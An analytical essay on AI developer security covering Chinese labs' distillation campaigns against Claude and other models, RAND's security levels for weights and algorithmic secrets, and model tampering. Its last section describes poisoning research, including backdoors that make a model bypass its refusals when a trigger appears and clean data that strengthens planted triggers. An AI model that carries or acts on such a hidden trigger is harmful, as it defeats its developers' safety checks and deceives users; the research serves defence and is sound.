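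Alibaba's campaign targeted the step-by-step reasoning of two Claude models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The seven laboratories used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. Some of their other methods would be hard to recognize from the questions alone. They gave Claude real users' conversations with the laboratories' own models, secretly passed customers' requests on to Claude, and bought transcripts of other people's sessions from resellers, which didn't require sending any queries themselves.

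On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The US agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

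According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They also send requests through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out user information, and through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations." If a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers they receive to detect whether a provider has started tampering with them.

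Some of the exchanges in these counts may not have been training data. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code to write and analyze its own software, and Begeek reports that one campaign linked to Moonshot used Claude to analyze images from surveillance cameras. Both uses may have broken Anthropic's rules without contributing to another model's training.

### How much of China's progress this explains

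The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. But the scale of a campaign is a poor guide to how much it helps. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, training on 59,000 examples worked little better than training on 1,000. A company could collect 100 million answers and benefit from only a small part of them.

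The advisory's details also raise doubts. Its list of models from which DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so the original versions can't have been trained on data from either. The agencies may have meant later versions and dated the campaign loosely. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as a free download. These problems make it harder to tell what each Chinese model took from each American one, but they don't undermine the evidence that the companies used American models on a large scale.

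The agencies say distillation lets the companies develop models much faster and spend less on training. The advisory calls DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role across China's AI industry.

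Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Anthropic's own description of distillation confirms that it is standard, and Fortune (2026) likewise questioned where industry standard practice begins. But the American complaint is mostly about access. A developer that uses false accounts and stolen cards to distill another company's model doesn't have permission, even if the training is identical to what that company does with its own model.

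Officials have also described the results differently. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on the campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his view that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that the imitators can't replicate the originals' full capabilities. Both descriptions can be true if an imitation does well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, as the ChatGPT imitations did in 2023.

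A fair test would train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. DeepSeek's comparison comes close, but it used answers from DeepSeek's own R1, which someone had to develop first. Those answers raised scores by about 26 points in mathematics and 7 in science. Distillation probably saves a developer much time and money on skills that another company's model already has. It can't by itself produce a model that is ahead of its teacher in every respect, and it doesn't supply the chips or the engineers. Policymakers may act before better measurements exist. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that beliefs about distillation were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not."

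### What RAND asks companies to do about it

It would be wrong to criticize RAND for overlooking these attacks, since both are on its list of vectors and its benchmarks include measures against them at the top three levels. The measures suit extraction much better than distillation:

| Measure | Level | Effect on extraction | Effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast one set of credentials can obtain answers | SL3 | Slows it | Slows it only for an imitator with few accounts |
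| Monitoring and blocking of suspicious queries | SL3 | Useful, because the queries look odd | Useful only if the queries look odd |
| Small random changes to outputs | SL4 | Strong, because the attack needs precise scores | Weak, because a slightly altered answer still teaches |
| Computing time that doesn't depend on the weights | SL5 | Removes clues from timing | None |

RAND gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a rate limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a single account would need about 150 years to receive a terabyte. (RAND's own estimate is only "months.") An attacker with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic counted in February, could in theory receive a terabyte in just over two days. No known extraction method comes close to that efficiency, so the limit is a reasonable defense against extraction.

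Distillation needs far less data. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 examples. If each had 5,000 tokens, one account could collect them all in 14 hours without exceeding RAND's limit. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at the same length, would take one account about 15 months, but 24,000 accounts could collect them in half an hour.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. RAND's suggested SL4 limit allows 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model, enough for about 12.5 billion tokens of ordinary text. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's set would need 4 billion tokens. So even a limit so strict that a company could hardly serve the public would let out enough text to train a good imitation of the model.

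The most relevant measure is RAND's monitoring requirement at SL3. Companies must look for queries that resemble distillation, add up unusual activity for each user and across all users, and refuse answers or suspend accounts when they find it. Such a system might detect thousands of new accounts asking similar questions. It would have more trouble detecting real people's requests that a laboratory passes on through a reseller, because honest customers ask the same questions.

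RAND suggests randomly changing a model's outputs, by adding a little noise to the probabilities or passing the answer through another model, while keeping the effect on legitimate users small. The noise can ruin the calculation that Carlini and colleagues used. These changes are less effective against imitation, because an answer that is still good enough for a customer to use is usually good enough for an imitator to learn from.

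The agencies recommend a more targeted version, in which a provider subtly worsens the answers it gives to suspected distillers. This would hurt imitators more, but a provider that suspected the wrong customer would secretly give that customer bad answers, perhaps about medicine or software security. The agencies also want providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with cloud companies and competitors. Sharing makes sense when an attacker spreads its queries across several providers, but it doesn't fit easily into a security level, because one company can't do it alone. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans, which also rely on sharing, would frighten Chinese laboratories.

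RAND considered its AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others on its lists and expected its recommendations to change quickly. It also acknowledged that the sealed hardware module it proposed for SL5 "does not protect against abuse of legitimate APIs." The system that Rinberg and colleagues designed to find weights hidden in a model's answers would not protect against such abuse either, because it confirms that each answer really came from the model, and someone training an imitation of the model wants genuine answers.

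A competitor could therefore train a good imitation of a model even if the company that developed it encrypted the weights, guarded its data center, screened its staff and passed every test of its storage. The company could reliably prevent this only by keeping the model from the public, but then it could not sell access to it. Restricting access to verified customers and hiding the model's reasoning would help, though some of the campaigns were designed to get around both.

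RAND's levels cover "mimicry" of the weights, meaning attacks that aim to obtain the weights "or a functional equivalent." RAND doesn't say how close an imitation has to be to count as equivalent, which makes a public model hard to grade. If scoring 90 percent as well as the original is enough, the developer of almost any popular model may fall short of SL3, since well-funded companies have presumably trained such imitations already. But distillation has hardly ever succeeded if only a near-perfect copy counts.

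A developer could at least measure the danger. It could give an outside team $1 million, RAND's limit for an OC3 operation, and let the team buy access through the same resellers that real imitators use. The team would train an imitation on the model's answers and test it on the abilities that worry the developer most, such as finding software flaws. It would then repeat the training and testing without those answers. The difference between the two scores would show how much ability the imitation gained through the public interface, and the developer could report that figure beside its security level.

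## Whether algorithmic secrets can be graded and guarded like weights

A developer that secures its weights and limits its public interface can still lose the know-how for building its next model. RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and published a separate set of levels for protecting it in July 2026. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 forecast of rapid AI progress, had already split RAND's scale into one grade for weights and another for algorithmic secrets. It is harder to say whether levels designed for a huge file can work for an idea that someone can explain in conversation.

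### What a secret is worth

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner begins his case for guarding algorithmic secrets with efficiency. Better techniques let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power, and he put the gain at roughly a factor of three each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar finding that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a factor of about four a year in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

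These gains compound, so at a factor of three per year, a developer that kept two years of techniques secret would get as much from one chip as a rival without them would get from nine. Aschenbrenner expected American secrets to become as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised China's computing costs only about threefold.

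The upper end of his range requires a long period of secrecy. At a factor of three a year, building a 100-fold advantage takes a little over four years without leaks. The measured rates also include published techniques, which rivals can already use, so a thief gains only the unpublished part.

Aschenbrenner was concerned about data as well as efficiency. He expected developers to run short of text to train on and thought they were already inventing the methods that would get them past this limit. A country without those methods could not get past it, however many chips it had. He therefore wanted the strongest protection for algorithmic secrets years before weights would need it.

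Algorithmic secrets can be very small. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, Amodei said some $100 million secrets "are a few lines of code." Participants in RAND's study said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is also small enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call had it been secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

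In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the leading AI companies had access to the most important secrets, and that a spy could pick some up at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether he was right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research stolen and that many more cases are likely. Two well-known thefts came before his prediction. An engineer took AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and a 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed details of its internal development, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes.

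### What a stolen secret doesn't provide

A thief who steals a training method still needs chips to train a model with it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, however good the techniques become, whoever spends more on chips gets a better model. A rival that stole every technique but had a tenth of the chips would catch up in efficiency but still train at a tenth of the scale.

How far techniques can make up for chips is disputed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They add that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Amodei thought DeepSeek's costs followed the industry's usual decline, but he worried that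 a Chinese company had, for the first time, matched the engineering innovations of the American leaders.

If he was right, rivals can discover for themselves some of what they would otherwise steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time before this happens an insight's shelf life, and say it ranges from weeks to years. Some ideas become apparent as soon as a product is on sale. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering, and could try to build one like it. But outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle change to the training process.

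Rediscovery isn't guaranteed, though. Aschenbrenner cites Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water. In Aschenbrenner's account, withholding Fermi's result helped doom the German bomb project. The example also shows that physicists could keep a small secret, at least for a few years in wartime.

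Keeping secrets is harder when people change employers often. Contracts and trade secret law can stop a departing researcher from taking documents, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that they don't cover general skill and experience. A researcher who has learned which approaches fail will avoid them in the next job without disclosing anything.

A leak does not always harm the public. A technique that makes models better at medical reasoning could help patients wherever it spreads, while one that makes it easier to build weapons could be very dangerous. Most techniques improve models in general, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that whether to share those is highly contested. Anthropic has kept some of its work secret and shared some. Amodei warns about spies, but he also said that the company published all its research on how to look inside models so that others could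 benefit. A security level can describe how well a company guards a technique, but the company first has to decide whether to keep the technique secret.

### Twenty experts and 44 attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method RAND used for weights. They recruited 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten answered in writing. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for past cases.

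The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether security measures could counter it. The team added up the answers, converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the two results to get a "gap score." If most experts thought a crime syndicate could carry out an attack and few thought the draft ISL3 measures would stop it, the gap showed that ISL3 was too weak. A gap in the other direction suggested that the level was stricter than necessary.

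This procedure changes what a score means. In RAND's work on weights, a 4 meant a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, whereas a 4 built from yes-or-no answers shows how many experts considered an attack feasible. If 16 out of 20 said yes, each of those 16 might have put the chance of success at 30 percent or at 90 percent. The meaning is even less clear because another chapter of the report describes the experts as rating feasibility from 1 to 5.

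Readers can't check the results either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores on secrets, but it covers a different subject and contains no scores. RAND, by contrast, published all 190 of its feasibility scores for weights.

The final list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. In this table, ordinary hacking combines the four categories for running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, and breaking or avoiding access controls:

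| Kind of attack | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking | 15 | 10 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, including surveillance | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

The team counts 38 of the 44 vectors for secrets as inherited from the list for weights, but the two lists can't match one for one, because the newer list has five fewer hacking vectors. The rise from 38 to 44 doesn't measure added danger, since the total depends on how finely the team divided each category. The change in emphasis is more informative, as spying on people, rooms and devices accounts for 25 of the vectors for secrets, compared with 15 of those for weights.

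Five of the six vectors that the team marks as new involve what people know, say or display:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation toward a secret
- surveillance from outside a building, for example with a telescope or a long-range microphone
- surveillance from inside, with hidden microphones or cameras
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person

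In the sixth, an attacker plants training data that teaches a company's own model to copy secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a trigger.

These methods work well for stealing short texts, though they would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91 percent of their attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category and thought even amateurs could use several of the other routes.

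### From guarding a file to dividing up knowledge

The defenses that work best for weights depend on the file being large. A cap of 400 kilobytes an hour on outgoing data, RAND's example for SL3, would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights by more than two centuries. A 20-page description of a training method is perhaps 40 kilobytes of plain text and could be sent out in six minutes under the same cap.

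A company can keep weights on a few servers, but researchers couldn't do their work if ideas were confined the same way. One secret usually takes several forms at once. A training method, for example, may exist as code, as an internal document, as a slide for executives and in the memories of the people who developed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore don't match controls to types of secret.

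Their main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups of staff so that no single person or computer holds all of them. Each level has the same class of attacker in view as the weight level with the same number, includes that level's measures and adds others:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Experimental models stay off the public internet; monitoring software runs on key devices |
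| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it; departing staff go through an exit procedure |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords; a ban on personal devices; screening of new staff |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof rooms; travel rules; reporting of personal relationships |
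| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | One compartment per person; a ban on remote work; separate suppliers; possibly housing on site |

As with weights, the goal at ISL5 is only that someone could plausibly claim the protection works.

Compartments make leaks less likely because fewer people know each secret. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company needed to know how to carry out a given breakthrough. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 37 percent if 1,000 people know it and 97 percent if 30 do. But he also accepted that more people would need to know the basic idea, and for some secrets the basic idea is most of the value.

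He was encouraged by trading firms, which stay profitable even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is slightly too optimistic because it leaves out firms that lost their secrets and went out of business. Foreign intelligence services also have less reason to seek a trading strategy than a method for building advanced AI.

### One training recipe at five levels

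Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show how compartments work. Its training team has found a recipe that produces a model of a given ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on a different team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe, so a thief needs only one person's login.

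At ISL2, Dr. Chen can't open the training team's files. Her manager asks that team's head, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the techniques. This depends on the team head's good judgment, since no formal system controls what gets shared.

At ISL3 the two teams have codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data. The person in charge of ALPINE must authorize the summary, and a colleague with access to ALPINE writes it. The summary goes through a channel that logs every transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An insider who asked many compartments for information would leave a visible pattern.

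ISL4 requires two people from ALPINE to approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy contains a marker unique to her, and the operating system restricts any file she derives from it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers can't decrypt ALPINE's files.

At ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. A spy who wanted both teams' secrets would have to recruit someone on each team or break into both buildings.

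The example is persuasive about hacking, because a stolen password exposes the whole recipe at ISL1 but only a summary from ISL2 onward. It is less persuasive about the risk from the summary, which Dr. Chen still receives even at ISL5. How a recipe's efficiency depends on its data may itself be a valuable secret, and a skilled competitor might work out the recipe from it. Whoever writes the summary has to judge how much it reveals, since encryption only controls who can read it.

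Compartments also protect a complicated recipe better than a simple idea. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs a spy agency $5 million to get inside each compartment. Stealing a method whose ten essential parts sit in ten compartments would cost $50 million, but stealing an idea that fits in one sentence would still cost $5 million. This matters because some of the most valuable insights are also the most compact.

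Markers and file restrictions are similarly limited, because they can trace or block a copied document but not a paraphrase from memory. One ISL4 measure can also detect leaks from memory. The company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a recipe with one setting changed, and watches for the altered version to appear elsewhere. An employee who repeated the wrong number from memory would reveal the leak. The company would have to choose the changes carefully, or its own researchers might waste time on a recipe that doesn't work.

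A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant trained on every team's files may suggest ALPINE's methods to someone in SUMMIT. At ISL2, companies review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and at ISL4 they ban outside coding assistants for sensitive work. An in-house assistant would still need different permissions for each compartment, which makes it less useful to people who want to combine ideas from different compartments.

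### Two grades for one company

RAND allows a developer to choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its secrets, in which case no single number can describe the company's security. Even two numbers may be too few, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply their levels to individual insights. A company could hold one recipe at ISL4 and share another freely among its staff.

The combination of WSL4 and ISL2 also leaves a large gap. Insiders belong to OC3, so a company at ISL2 doesn't claim it can stop its own researchers from selling what they know. In the Google case, according to the indictment that *Situational Awareness* quotes, the engineer copied source code into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Unlike ISL2, ISL3 includes monitoring for sensitive data leaving the network and controls on copying text into unapproved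 apps. These measures might well have stopped him from taking the files, but not from explaining the code to a new employer.

Under RAND's lists, a company can hardly protect its secrets at a higher level than its weights, because each ISL includes the measures of the matching weight level. A company that completes the ISL4 list has also completed WSL4. Aschenbrenner wanted strong protection for secrets years before strong protection for weights, but a company that followed his advice using these lists would have to pay for both at once.

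### What the levels leave undecided

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to assess how much damage the theft of an insight would do, and to rank the measures within a level. The framework therefore lacks the damage figures a company most needs before it commits to ISL4 or ISL5.

Companies could supply some of these figures from their own records. For each important technique of the past few years, a company could note when its researchers found it and when a competitor first published or used something equivalent. If most techniques stayed exclusive for six months, few would justify a facility that takes years to build. If a handful stayed exclusive for three years, the company could look for what those had in common and protect similar ones more strictly.

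The panel was also small for a framework with five levels and 44 vectors, and most of its 20 members were security specialists. RAND had consulted 32 people about weights, many from leading AI companies. For secrets, it lists only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, although researchers are best placed to judge how much a summary reveals or how much a compartment slows their work. RAND also asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on a draft. Their comments could have exposed missing or misplaced measures, but they don't make the panel's votes more representative.

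The experts agreed on the importance of compartments and staff security, and on most of what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. They disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, which the intelligence specialists mostly favored, and about measures that slow research down. The dispute over those measures was about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify slowing research, a question the framework leaves open. Neither side denied the threat or the lost productivity.

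Aschenbrenner thought security was clearly worth the slowdown for the United States as a whole. If it slowed every American developer by 10 percent, the country would still keep the lead it built at that slower pace, but without security it would lose its lead entirely. He considered this a problem for the government to solve because a single company might refuse to slow down for fear of its competitors.

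His conclusion depends on how fast a rival can progress without stealing anything. Suppose American developers make ten steps of progress a year and a foreign rival makes six on its own. If every American secret leaks, the rival keeps pace. If security stops all leaks but slows the Americans to nine steps, they gain three steps on the rival each year. If it slows them to five, they lose one step to the rival each year. ISL3 would probably cause something like the smaller slowdown, since defense contractors already work under similar rules. ISL5 could cause something like the larger one, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas and its rules would keep them in one.

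## Whether levels built against theft also stop tampering

Weights and algorithmic secrets both need protection from people who want to read or copy them. Protecting a model's integrity is a separate matter, because an attacker can alter a model without taking anything. Changing some of the numbers in a weight file, unlike copying it, can change how the original model works. The attacker may send nothing out while doing this, in which case alarms that watch for outgoing data won't go off.

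Tampering can also start much earlier than theft. An attacker can plant text on the web years before a developer collects it for training, when there are no weights to steal yet.

### What tampering looks like

Poisoning means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The developer would probably notice if the model misbehaved all the time, so an attacker can instead plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a certain word or phrase, which testers who don't know it are unlikely to try.

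Someone with access to the finished weights can get a similar result more directly by training the model a little further or replacing the file with an altered one. An employee could use any of these methods to make a model secretly favor one executive, company or government. The employee would have a large advantage over a stranger who plants text on the web, because the employee may know which tests the model has to pass.

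Both of RAND's frameworks leave out these threats. RAND's 2024 report covers tampering only where it helps a thief. One of the report's attack vectors includes altering chips, data labels or a model, but mainly as ways to run malicious code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise cover integrity only where it affects confidentiality. Their list includes planted training data that teaches a company's model to leak secrets, but not data that teaches it to write faulty code for customers.

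### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of training data an attacker controls, such as 0.1 percent. This implied that larger models are safer, because they learn from more text and the attacker has to plant more poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

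The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

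Planting that many documents may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of a commonly used training set. That is more than a thousand times the poisoned share that worked on their largest model.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. This backdoor would be more useful to a spy than one that makes a model produce gibberish. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a model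 without the backdoor.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model, because the largest model in the experiment is small by current standards and the planted behaviors were simple. An attacker might need many more documents to teach a model to sabotage code only for certain customers. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early survives later safety training, and the earlier research they cite is inconclusive. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when triggered. A developer could also filter out documents full of random characters, although a careful attacker would write something less conspicuous.

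### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test suspicious data by training a small model on it and watching how the model behaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where this test gives false reassurance.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a public model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

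Longer training doesn't explain the change, since training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time. The team found the same effect with other kinds of data. The table shows how often each model displayed the planted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Planted behavior | Without clean data | With clean data |
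|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 100,000 number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 obsolete bird names | 20,000 current bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| 500 mislabeled images of digits | 9,000 correctly labeled images | Misreading other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model could link German to either one. In simplified form, if a is the strength of the link to the task and b the strength of the link to the trigger, the poisoned data requires only that

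a + b = 1

Training on this data alone tends to put the weight on the task. Michael then gets an English answer to an ordinary question, because it doesn't involve number lists. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or any influence from the German instruction. They push a toward 0 and therefore b toward 1, so the name alone is enough to produce German.

One of the experiments didn't require a malicious outsider. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating that include an instruction to cheat, so that the model won't cheat without that instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 such examples. When given the instruction to cheat, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal instruction,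 that rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under the normal instruction hardly changed, so a test without the instruction to cheat would have missed the problem.

These results come from language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and an even smaller image classifier, and most of the planted behaviors were harmless. The attacks on the language models needed hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples in a fairly small training set. The attack with number lists depends on the same model writing the lists and learning from them, so an outsider couldn't easily use it against a model that only its developer can run. But the attack with bird names needs no access to the model, because the names came from an old book.

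### Sorting the measures against theft

Some of RAND's measures against theft also make tampering harder, some do nothing about it, and a few make it harder to find:

| Measure | Level | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing software with a known-good copy | SL3 | Detects altered software, and could detect altered weights |
| Approval of sensitive code by two people | SL3 | Hinders a lone insider, but doesn't cover training data |
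| Screening and monitoring of staff | SL3 | Helps against dishonest insiders of either kind |
| Verified build process for all software | SL4 | Catches some altered software, but not malicious source code |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL3 to SL5 | None |
| Shielding against leaked signals | SL4 and SL5 | None |
| No direct reading of the weights | SL3 | Mixed, because it also hinders inspection |
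| Few copies of the weights | SL3 | Mixed, because investigators may need old copies |

Comparison with a known-good copy is the easiest theft protection to extend to tampering. At SL3, a company keeps a read-only master copy of the software that protects its weights, which RAND calls a "gold image," and frequently checks the software in use against it. RAND notes that companies could use the same method to protect the integrity of the whole system. For example, a company could record a digital fingerprint of its finished weights and check it later to detect any change. But a match would show only that the weights had not changed since the fingerprint was recorded, so the check would miss any corruption caused by poisoned data during training.

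Approval rules have a similar gap. Besides the two-person rule, RAND's SL4 list calls for a delay of about 24 hours on changes to the code through which people reach the weights, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Because both rules apply to code, an engineer who can't alter the security software alone might still be able to add 250 documents to a training set.

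The supply chain requirement at SL4 helps a company check how a supplier built a piece of software. RAND warns that the requirement doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or a malicious supplier, and that it doesn't cover the other programs the software depends on. It also doesn't apply to datasets, so a company would need a separate record of where its training documents came from and who had handled them.

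Limits on outgoing data are among the strongest defenses against theft, but they do not stop tampering. One of RAND's options for SL3 is a server that runs any code but caps its output. If a company relied only on this option, a dishonest researcher could upload a program that retrains the model to obey a trigger. The program would need to output only a line confirming that it had finished. To prevent this, the company would have to make the weights on that server read-only or review code before it runs.

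Restricting direct access to the weights reduces the number of people who could alter them, but it also hinders those who look for signs of tampering. RAND observes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, break its SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights. Researchers can still do such work on an isolated network, but RAND would limit that network to 50 people. At SL4, outsiders are never allowed access to the weights, so an independent auditor would have to search for a backdoor mostly by asking the model questions.

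Old copies of a model create a similar conflict. RAND lists forgotten checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training, among the poorly guarded copies a thief might find. Someone investigating a backdoor would want those checkpoints, because comparing them could show when the backdoor first appeared. A company can protect them as well as it protects the finished weights, but then it has more files to guard.

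### A wider level or a separate scale

The SL5 Task Force chose to widen the existing level. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's most important assets (availability means that authorized people can use an asset when they need it). They count a model's inputs among these assets because an attacker could poison them. Their draft would add a checkpoint for all data from outside:

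1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems.
2. Automated detectors search it for poisoning and other attacks, whether it consists of text, images, audio, video or code.
3. Data that passes may enter. Flagged data stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.
4. The company records which version of the detector checked each dataset, so that it can check again when detectors improve.

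Other parts of the draft protect the model after the data has arrived. AI chips must verify their own startup software and refuse any code without a valid digital signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively where the weights are kept, and every program must be tested and signed before it runs there. This would close the gap in RAND's SL3 option unless the testers missed what the dishonest researcher's program did.

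The data checkpoint is much less certain to work. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's detectors too weak to stop sophisticated attackers and require companies to invest in better ones. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues also expose a weakness in checking outside data in a staging area, before the company mixes it with its own. A list of old bird names would look innocent there, and a small model trained on it alone would mostly behave normally. Testers could instead train on a sample of the final mixture, but they would still have to guess the trigger.

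Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no counterpart to RAND's framework, which suggests creating a separate scale. Widening SL5 to cover tampering would instead let companies plan shared measures, such as staff screening and signed code, only once. But a single label can hide which threats a company has prepared for. The SL5 draft already has this problem, because Thiergart and colleagues let the rules for secure buildings depend on whether a company is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage. Two companies could therefore build to different rules and both report SL5.

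Separate grades for theft and tampering would also suit developers who publish their weights. These developers don't need a grade for protection against theft, but people who download a published model have good reason to ask whether anyone tampered with it.

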